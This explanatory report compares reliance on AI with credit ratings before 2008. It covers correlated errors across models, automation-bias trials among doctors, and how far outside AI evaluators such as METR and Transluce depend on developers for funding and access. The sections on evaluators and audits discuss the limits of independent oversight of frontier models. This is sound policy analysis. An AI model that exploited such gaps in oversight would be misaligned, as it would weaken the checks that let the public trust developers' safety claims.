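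The committee also feared being overwhelmed by submissions. STOC had received about 800 in each of the two previous years. Submissions to another theory conference, SODA, had risen by 50 per cent in a year, and those to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had tripled to 60,000. The committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 papers. In November 2026, STOC's public list had 1,665 submissions, even though no author could be listed on more than five.

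Authors and reviewers may use AI, but every listed author must be human and takes responsibility for the content, and authors must disclose any substantial use of AI. They must also post their papers publicly under their own names and provide a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears on screen and presents the main ideas. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI for help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

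This is a tougher test of understanding than a questionnaire, because the authors have to demonstrate it. Watching the videos would also take far less time than reading the papers. If one committee member watched each 25-minute video, all 1,665 would take about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 members.

The test has obvious gaps. An author can rehearse a script that an AI wrote, and viewers cannot interrupt a recording to ask questions. A paper can pass even if only one of its authors understands the work. A brilliant researcher may also give a poor talk. A short live interview would be harder to fake, but arranging interviews for 1,665 papers would take much more work.

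Nobody knows how many authors fail to understand their papers, and the committee gives its own judgement, not a count. The growth in submissions fits that judgement, but submissions would also grow if researchers who understand their work were using AI to write faster. The committee describes the rules as experiments, and authors will not hear its decisions until February 2027.

Other people or a proof-checking program can establish that a mathematical proof is correct even if its author can't explain it, so believing the proof isn't overreliance. Mortgage ratings can't be verified this way, and a bank rarely has such a check for a credit model or a contract summary. It usually has only a record of past performance. Somebody has to notice when that record stops being a good guide, which requires the understanding that STOC is trying to preserve.

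### Few suppliers and shared errors

When many firms buy from the same suppliers, their systems could fail together. In 2024 the regulators asked firms to name their top three model providers, and the three most popular made up 44 per cent of the answers, up from 18 per cent in 2022. That is well below S&P's share of mortgage ratings before the crisis. Cloud computing is more concentrated. In the 2026 survey, three companies accounted for 79 per cent of reported relationships with cloud and computing providers.

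Using several suppliers helps less if their models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models on two public collections of test questions and on a task of screening job applicants. On one of the collections, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match only a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

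This weakens the safeguard of having one model check another. Suppose two models each get 10 per cent of questions wrong, with four options per question, and a firm investigates whenever they disagree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 0.3 per cent. Suppose instead that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half of the time, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60 per cent of the time. They will then give the same wrong answer on 3 per cent of questions, about nine times as often. Matching AAA ratings from S&P and Moody's were similarly weak evidence that a security was safe, though for a different reason.

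Customers can also suffer when lenders share a model. If each lender wrongly refuses 5 per cent of sound applicants and the lenders' errors are independent, a sound applicant who tries three lenders has a one in 8,000 chance of being refused by all of them. If all three instead use the same model in the same way, the chance is one in 20.

Shared errors are also hard to see in advance. If 100 firms each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious AI failure in any year, there will be one failure a year on average, whether or not they share a system. But if they all depend on one system and fail only when it does, there is a 90 per cent chance of no failures in ten years, after which all 100 may fail together. A regulator looking back on those ten years would have as little warning as someone who studied mortgage defaults while house prices were rising.

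Kim and colleagues' measurements have limits as a guide for businesses. Some test questions contain a tempting wrong answer that many people would also choose, and an error in the answer key makes two correct models appear to share a mistake. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. A firm should also compare the shared errors of AI models with those of the employees it would otherwise use, who may have taken the same courses and follow the same manual. Sharing a supplier also has an advantage, because once one customer finds a fault, the supplier can correct it for everyone, which nobody could do for the mortgages inside a CDO.

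The British Treasury has designated four of the shared suppliers as critical third parties: the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Oracle's British company. Regulators were due to start overseeing them in July 2026. The new powers cover only resilience, so regulators can use them to check whether a cloud service would survive a cyberattack, but not to address a model that runs without interruption and gives every bank the same wrong answer.

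### How easily firms can change supplier

The risk from a shared supplier is smaller if customers can leave. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, had adopted Chinese models with downloadable weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), published in The Record, describes their warning that removing the models later would take years. The chairs want to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

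The warning is a forecast by politicians who are arguing for restrictions, and some of their own evidence counts against it. Companies chose the Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise, which suggests that buyers compare suppliers and take up new ones. A company that has downloaded a model can also keep running it if the developer stops supporting it, and can move it to another cloud provider. Wraight reports a related argument from techUK, a trade body for technology companies, that British financial firms do not need to own their technology as long as they have control and choice.

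Adopting a new model is easier than removing an old one, however. A firm that has customised a model with its own data has to repeat that work on the replacement and retest every system that used the old model. In 2024 the median large international bank in the British survey had 49 uses of AI. If all 49 depended on one model, and a single team needed two weeks to retest each, the change would take almost two years. With seven teams it would take 14 weeks. How long removal takes therefore depends heavily on how many competent testers a firm employs, and it would need the same people to check the systems in the first place.

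AI models do not yet have a common standard like the one that kept banks using the Gaussian copula, so a firm can replace its model without consulting other firms. But firms expect to become more dependent on third parties. In the 2026 survey, 40 per cent of respondents rated critical third-party dependence a high or severe concern, and 63 per cent expected it to be one within three years.

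## Experiments: when people check a machine's advice

Most British financial firms have people review AI output, but this review can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it adequately. Researchers measure this bias by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and recording how they respond. People may act on wrong advice, or they may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

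### Measuring both kinds of mistake

Someone who rejected all advice would never follow wrong advice, so rarely following wrong advice doesn't prove good judgement. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends measuring both how often people catch AI errors and how often they leave correct output alone.

Suppose a machine advises on 100 cases and is right in 90. One user accepts all the advice. Another rejects half of the bad advice but also a tenth of the good, and every rejection reverses the decision.

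| | Accepts everything | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Right decisions | 90 | 86 |

The user who checks makes four more mistakes than one who accepts everything. To do better, she would have to reject fewer than five of the 90 correct answers. But the two kinds of mistake may not cost the same. If following wrong advice costs £1,000 and rejecting good advice costs £100, her mistakes cost £5,900, compared with £10,000 for the user who accepts everything.

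Checking also becomes harder to justify as the machine improves. If the machine were right 99 times in 100, the same checker would make about 90 right decisions, nine fewer than someone who always accepted its advice.

The calculation also depends on which cases count as acceptance. A person who had already reached the machine's answer has not accepted its advice, so *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts only the cases in which the person's first decision differed from the advice. If the checker in the example had reached 70 of the 90 correct answers by herself, only the other 20 would show how she responds to good advice. Her nine rejections would then be 45 per cent of the cases counted, rather than 10 per cent.

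### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The participants were 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

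The physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. If the errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, the average loss in those cases was about 28 points. This is a large effect, especially since using the advice was optional. About 70 per cent of the physicians consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. But every physician had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

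An error rate of 50 per cent is also unusually high. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, used GPT-4's own mistakes. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real patients from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and the rest received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. GPT-4's best guess was right in 75 per cent of cases. When it was wrong, radiologists who saw it with little or no explanation followed it in 25 to 31 per cent of cases. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gave the model's wrong top answer in 63 to 80 per cent of those cases, even though the list showed them alternatives.

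Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, most with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with a real AI system, whose predictions were substantially wrong for about half the images. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

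In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants moved across the threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected an error 29 times and abandoned a right answer 38 times. Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7 per cent, but they divide by all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right. The rate among cases where participants could have made this mistake must be higher. But some participants might have crossed the threshold on a second attempt even without advice, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided. Overall, the AI reduced the average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no time limit.

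People using a machine's advice can also overlook problems that it fails to flag. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI had failed to flag was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. But this kind of failure is easy to overlook in an office, because there is no wrong suggestion to notice.

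The same review describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Some apparent overtrust in machines may therefore be ordinary deference to a source that seems competent, which people also showed toward AAA ratings.

### People who rejected good advice

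Several studies found that people can also give good advice too little weight. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared samples from the West Point military academy and the American public, and found that both rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. Gies Business (2026) describes two experiments in which auditors discounted good AI-supported advice from specialists, apparently because the new technology threatened their confidence in their own skills.

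In a trial, 50 American physicians scored 76 per cent on complex cases with GPT-4 and 74 per cent with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians may have dismissed good suggestions or asked the wrong questions, but Sánchez points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

The result does not hold everywhere. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports another trial in Pakistan, in which 58 physicians worked on six cases. Those with a language model scored 71.4 per cent, compared with 42.6 per cent for those without. Less experienced physicians gained most. People whose unaided answers are often wrong have more to gain from accepting advice, even if it contains errors.

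Studies outside the laboratory have produced null results too. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews the first randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores for judges, which found no significant effect. Judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, but that figure does not measure reliance, because they would have made many of the same decisions anyway. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors in real clinics who had received a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who had not. A classification program could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes, which is evidence against wholesale copying, though this test could miss a few changed decisions.

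The choice of participants may explain some of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four studies without it used experts doing tasks from their own work. Five of the nine that found bias used online workers, who try to finish many tasks quickly and have no stake in the answers. The more recent medical experiments show that expertise doesn't fully protect against the bias, but results from online workers probably exaggerate the problem for professionals.

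### Why accepting worse advice can be rational

The management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua suggested, from an earlier experiment with recruiters, that better AI advice can lead people to put in less effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a formula for when effort is worthwhile. Let P(AI) be the chance that the advice is right and P(H) the chance that the person would be right after working alone. A right decision earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and working alone costs effort λ. A person who wants the best expected result accepts the advice when:

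P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose the reward and the penalty are both £1 and avoiding the effort is worth 10 pence. The last term is then 0.05, so someone who would be right 90 per cent of the time alone accepts any advice that is right at least 85 per cent of the time. This person knows exactly how accurate the machine is and still accepts worse answers to save effort. Raising the stakes or making checking easier narrows the gap, but giving the person more information about the machine's accuracy does not.

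The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people correcting AI-generated labels left more errors in place when a correction took extra work. A firm that asks staff to write a report every time they override a system, but lets them approve its output with one click, may therefore discourage the checking it wants.

### Explanations, time pressure, training and accountability

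Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists did best when GPT-4 set out its reasoning step by step. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of radiologists working alone. The paper attributes the gain to explanations helping radiologists catch the model's errors, but its figures give little support for this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4 per cent of the time when GPT-4 reasoned step by step, and 30.6 per cent of the time when it gave only a wrong diagnosis and a faulty comment. GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it reasoned in steps. When the researchers kept only the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the benefit of the explanations was no longer significant. An earlier study cited in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* found that explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was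 right or wrong.

The pathology experiment tested time pressure by giving participants only ten seconds per image for half of the images. They abandoned right answers equally often with and without the limit, 19 times in 280 estimates in each condition. But when they did so under time pressure, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it. They also gave the AI's prediction more weight. With only 19 abandoned answers in each condition, Rosbach and colleagues could easily have missed a difference in frequency, and a countdown may not reproduce the pressure of a long day with too many cases.

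Experience reduces the harm from wrong advice but doesn't eliminate it. In an earlier experiment, which Sánchez also reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

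It is less clear whether training helps. All 44 physicians had taken the same course, so the trial shows that trained people can still make mistakes, but not how untrained people would have done. Deloitte's staff had also been trained to check AI output, yet their report cited books that did not exist.

Accountability could push people toward either accepting or rejecting a machine's advice. A doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to an opinion article that Sánchez cites. The article advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation. Such records would let a hospital see when its staff disagree with the system,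 much as the SEC's rule on rating agencies made overrides visible. But they might also make staff more inclined to choose whatever is easiest to defend, so more accountability won't necessarily lead to better checking.

### Paying people to be right

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In one experiment, without payment for accuracy, people who could ask the AI declined 2 per cent of the questions and answered 11 per cent correctly, while people who could not ask it declined 32 per cent and answered 28 per cent correctly.

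The researchers then paid 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. People asked for advice 4.5 times out of six on average, down from 5.3, and their share of right answers rose from 11 to 16 per cent. They declined to answer 8 per cent of the questions, still far less than the 41 per cent among people with the same incentive but no AI. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of pay on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they found no significant sign of this in three experiments. Because the advice was nearly always wrong, the experiments cannot show whether pay would make people reject good advice.

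Feedback may do as much as money to make people check a machine's advice. In an experiment by Shaw and Nave with 450 participants, half received a 20-cent bonus for accuracy and learned at once whether each answer was right. They rejected 42 per cent of the faulty advice, compared with 20 per cent among participants who got neither, PsyPost reports. Because the same people got both the bonus and the feedback, we can't tell how much each contributed. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a loan was sound, as the buyers of AAA tranches did with their investments.

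Accuracy bonuses do not always work. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), unaided raters were 67.3 per cent accurate without a bonus and 68.9 per cent accurate with one, a difference that could be due to chance. With AI assistance, the bonus neither raised overall accuracy significantly nor reduced overreliance.

Holstein and colleagues tested a more precise incentive with 180 online participants, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. The second group earned 3 pence for each right answer, plus another 3 pence if they had chosen to work alone. The third group also earned 3 pence for each right answer, plus another 6 pence if they had worked alone on a picture where the AI was unsure.

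| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice without trying alone | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Right answers in five minutes (approximate) | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. On pictures that people usually recognise better than the AI, the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 50 to 57 per cent, as intended. But people also relied less on the AI on pictures where it was better than they were. With a bonus on every picture, many participants took the money without doing the work. They chose to answer alone and then gave the AI's answer in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent without a bonus.

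The last row of the table multiplies average accuracy by the average number of pictures completed. The group with the targeted bonus was the most accurate but produced the fewest right answers, because its members worked more slowly. An employer who judged the three schemes by output per hour would rank them in the opposite order from one who judged them by accuracy. A firm can therefore reduce the share of decisions in which people over-rely on the machine without gaining anything.

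### The Swedish mammography trial

Relying on a machine can be the right choice when its results have passed a good test. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the usual reading by two radiologists. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. It also marked suspicious areas for them.

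AI-supported reading detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent for standard reading. Both cleared 98.5 per cent of the women without cancer, so AI support helped find more cancers without raising more false alarms. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. The study meets the two-sided standard better than most laboratory studies do, because it counts both missed cancers and false alarms among ordinary patients.

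The detection percentage is the share of cancers found at screening, out of those plus the cancers that appear before the next screening round. With AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and another 1.55 appeared before the next round, which gives 80.5 per cent. Without AI, the figures were 5.0 and 1.76. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.21 fewer appeared between rounds, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared later, and some might never have harmed the patient. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

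The trial also does not show how often radiologists followed wrong advice. They may have often shown automation bias and still found more cancers overall, because the AI's correct advice outweighed it. For a patient, the overall result matters more than the radiologist's independence. Buyers of ABS CDOs had no comparable evidence that relying on a model improved overall results.

### When the machine is switched off

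AI can help doctors find growths during colonoscopy, but using it may weaken their own skill. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, AI that marked possible growths in real time raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Sánchez reports that the 19 experienced endoscopists there found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of these unassisted procedures in the three months before the introduction and 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

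The study covered 1,443 procedures, and the drop is unlikely to be pure chance. But the researchers did not assign anyone at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. Doctors might also have used the AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving lower-risk patients for unassisted procedures. Three months is too short to tell whether any loss lasts.

Even if the whole drop was loss of skill, AI might still be worth using. Suppose detection rises by 14.4 percentage points when the AI is on and falls by 6 when it is off. An endoscopist who used it in more than about three in ten procedures would find more adenomas in total than one who never used it. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different hospitals. The loss of skill would matter most if the AI broke down, or if it started to miss a new type of growth and nobody could tell.

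Reliance could also reinforce itself through loss of skill. Under Holstein and colleagues' formula, a person whose unaided accuracy falls should accept worse advice than before. Staff who then check less get less practice, and their accuracy may fall further. Each step would be reasonable for the individual, but the firm would gradually have fewer people who could recognise a failing system.

### Sceptics who comply

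Participants in these experiments could reject advice without upsetting an auditor or a colleague. Traders and modellers who distrusted the Gaussian copula could not reject it so freely, and an observer who recorded only their decisions to use it would have wrongly concluded that they trusted it.

Adding a penalty for rejecting the system's advice to Holstein and colleagues' formula shows how strong this pressure can be. In the earlier example, someone who was right 90 per cent of the time alone would accept advice that was right 85 per cent of the time. If rejecting the advice also costs this person 50 pence, perhaps because a manager asks questions or a payment is late, the formula's last term rises from 0.05 to 0.30, and the person accepts advice that is right only 60 per cent of the time. A bonus for accuracy would help only if it were large enough to outweigh that cost.

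To measure the effect, researchers would have to vary what people lose by disagreeing, in workplaces where colleagues depend on the same system, and follow what happens after someone rejects the advice. In most of these experiments, rejecting the advice changes the answer at once, but in a firm someone else may have to act on the rejection, as with the UBS auditors' warning about CDOs.

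## Documents and laws: who pays AI evaluators and who gives them access

A company that cannot test a supplier's AI system can rely on someone else's test, much as pension funds relied on credit ratings. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Developers did 68 per cent of these evaluations internally. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly in different developers' system cards, and in some cases a developer had helped to fund the evaluator.

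### Who tests AI systems

Governments run some of the evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to an international network of such bodies, which completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. This prevents developers from tuning a model to the test, whereas arrangers before 2008 could run a CDO through the rating agencies' own software until it passed. A taxpayer-funded institute also doesn't have to please a client. But Britain set up its institute without legal power to demand access to models, so the institute had to rely on developers' cooperation.

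Non-profits do much of the best-known work evaluating the most capable models, usually called frontier models. They rely largely on donations, which can be large. Epoch AI, for example, builds tests and tracks AI progress. Its *Funders* lists a single grant of $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

Commercial testers mostly work for companies that use AI. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* interviewed several of them, including Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing company Humane Intelligence. She gave the example of an insurer whose AI agent decides whether a customer's appeal is valid. No ready-made test exists for such an agent, so she has to work out with the client what a good result would be. She says this happens in every project. The rating agencies, by contrast, had their own criteria. Shea Brown, who runs another testing company,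 told Fathom that clients cannot tell which firms can do the work.

Accounting firms are entering the market too. PwC is thought to be furthest along, according to the legal scholar Katja Langenbucher in *AI Gatekeepers* (2026). These firms already have rules on independence, but they also sell other services. In November 2026 Britain's accounting regulator warned audit firms not to overhype their use of AI to win extra work from clients (Hodge 2026, *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*).

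Developers largely decide which outsiders see confidential material. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to its members. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes too far in stating that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they have selected. That statement is much closer to the truth for unreleased models, training methods and internal safety records.

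### METR and Transluce

METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, is probably the most prominent of the non-profits. Its donors include foundations, the British AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR says it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Barnes, had earlier written in *Quick takes* that it was open to donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

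OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR free access to their models, for its general research as well as for evaluations.

The terms of that access have varied a lot, even at a single developer. In September 2026 METR published a short assessment of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR 2026). METR worked unpaid and could query the model for ten business days. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 tests, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text.

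Six weeks later, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The company therefore wants outsiders to look at the material and publish their conclusions.

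The first large result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removals, list the important kinds of evidence it had to leave out, and state its main conclusions freely.

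That may well be a good reason, but a reader can't check the reasoning. Investors before 2008 could read most of the rating agencies' criteria. Here the reader has METR's judgement, its reputation and a description of what is missing. METR also says that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so another expert who saw all of it might have disagreed.

Transluce, another non-profit, has a different policy, which allows paid evaluations if it discloses the payment, though it had not yet done any. In 2025 it received 32 per cent of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. It had received nothing from the companies themselves. The policy bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that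 developer's systems.

The combined 38 per cent is not far below the 44 per cent of revenue that Moody's drew from structured finance before the crisis. The resemblance is limited, because Moody's lost a fee whenever it lost a deal, whereas no donation to Transluce depends on a particular result. But employees who own shares in a developer would lose money if an unfavourable evaluation reduced its value, and Transluce could lose them as donors. The policy also counts only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so the 38 per cent would not include a donation from someone who had left Anthropic but kept the shares.

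### Paying for a test and permitting it

An evaluator can refuse all of a developer's money and still need its permission. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes this point about METR, which drew on a wide range of donors to avoid depending on any one of them but tests unreleased models only because companies let it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, says of evaluators: "We are their subordinate and depend on access to their APIs." (An API is the connection through which outside programs use a model.)

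An AI evaluator has more trouble replacing a developer than an accounting firm has replacing a client. An accounting firm with 500 equally large clients loses 0.2 per cent of its revenue if one leaves. METR names five developers it has worked with. If its work were spread evenly among them, losing one would cut off a fifth of that work. METR could hardly find another company of the same kind to replace it, and even a large donation would not restore the lost access.

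Funding reforms therefore solve only part of the problem. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, because donations are unpredictable and too small. No evaluator would then depend on a fee from the company it was testing. But the article suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, so the industry would still influence who received the money. Each company could still decide which evaluators to give access. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would handle accreditation as well as funding, so it could also help with the choice of evaluator.

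METR's record is the best evidence that this dependence doesn't always silence an evaluator. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In a review published that May, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think Anthropic's report "adequately supports its conclusion". Five months later, Anthropic responded by giving METR more access. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

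It is hard to imagine S&P publishing a similar remark about a client's CDO and then getting more work from the client. But this is only one evaluator and one developer. An evaluator that lost its access after a harsh private comment might never publish anything, so the public record mostly contains the relationships that survived. METR disagreed with Anthropic about how well Anthropic had argued its case and where a threshold lay, but nobody has yet seen what would happen if an evaluator concluded that a developer should withdraw its most profitable model.

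In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that the arrangement is worthless as a check because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. He also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

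Gyges was responding to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison fails on legal authority, because an AI company can revoke its invitation to evaluators, while a bank can't send its supervisor home. But legal authority wasn't enough before 2008, when the Swiss supervisor of UBS missed the danger, as it later admitted. An evaluator who can't stop anything can still be useful if it notices a problem and is allowed to tell the public. The arrangement has already produced published disagreement, so calling it "worthless" is too harsh.

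### The proposal for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a much more formal system. Some of its 48 authors work for organisations that might gain from a larger market for audits, including METR (three authors), Transluce, Apollo Research and Fathom. The listed authors do not necessarily agree with everything in the paper.

Under the proposal, private auditors would verify what a developer says about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best standards. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because testing one model can miss dangers from careless management or poor security. They would state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and the conclusions would lapse when those assumptions no longer held. This would avoid what happened at S&P, which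 left old ratings in place after its analysts had made the rating model stricter.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and look at the company more broadly. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but neither that level nor the third is feasible yet. Even today's most thorough evaluations therefore depend a good deal on the developer's honesty. S&P relied on similar honesty when it rated pools of loans without checking the data.

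Several of the proposed rules on independence address problems that the rating agencies had:

- Auditors would disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.
- People moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait before taking up certain work.
- A public-interest body would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

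That last body is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron's collapse. The paper does not settle who should pay. It calls for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Until someone finds a way to do that, the developer would presumably pay in many cases.

### What AEF-1 asks of evaluators

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI. The forum's standard, AEF-1, covers independence, access and transparency, and comes with a checklist that evaluators can publish beside their results. Transluce's *Governance* dates the standard to 4 December 2025, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR staff contributed to it.

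On 28 November 2026, the social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman attacked the Forum's claim to independence in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. People involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1. In a second essay, published on 3 December, he argued that AEF-1 had many gaps. The table lists its clauses on independence beside his objections.

| Clause | What it requires | What Bak-Coleman says it misses |
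|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The developer did not control the evaluator's organisation or finances | Control by a competing developer |
| 2.3 | The evaluator publishes and applies a policy on conflicts of interest | – |
| 2.4 | The evaluator discloses possible conflicts relevant to the evaluation | Many ties to family, friends and colleagues |
| 2.4(3) | It discloses stakes that the developer's competitors hold in it | Such stakes need only disclosure |
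| 2.4(5) | It says whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers |

Bak-Coleman's objection to clause 2.4(5) is the most convincing. The checklist covers only jobs that people hold during the evaluation, while the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. He gives three examples. One person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic. A co-author of a Transluce report on OpenAI's GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the checklist did not include the earlier job.

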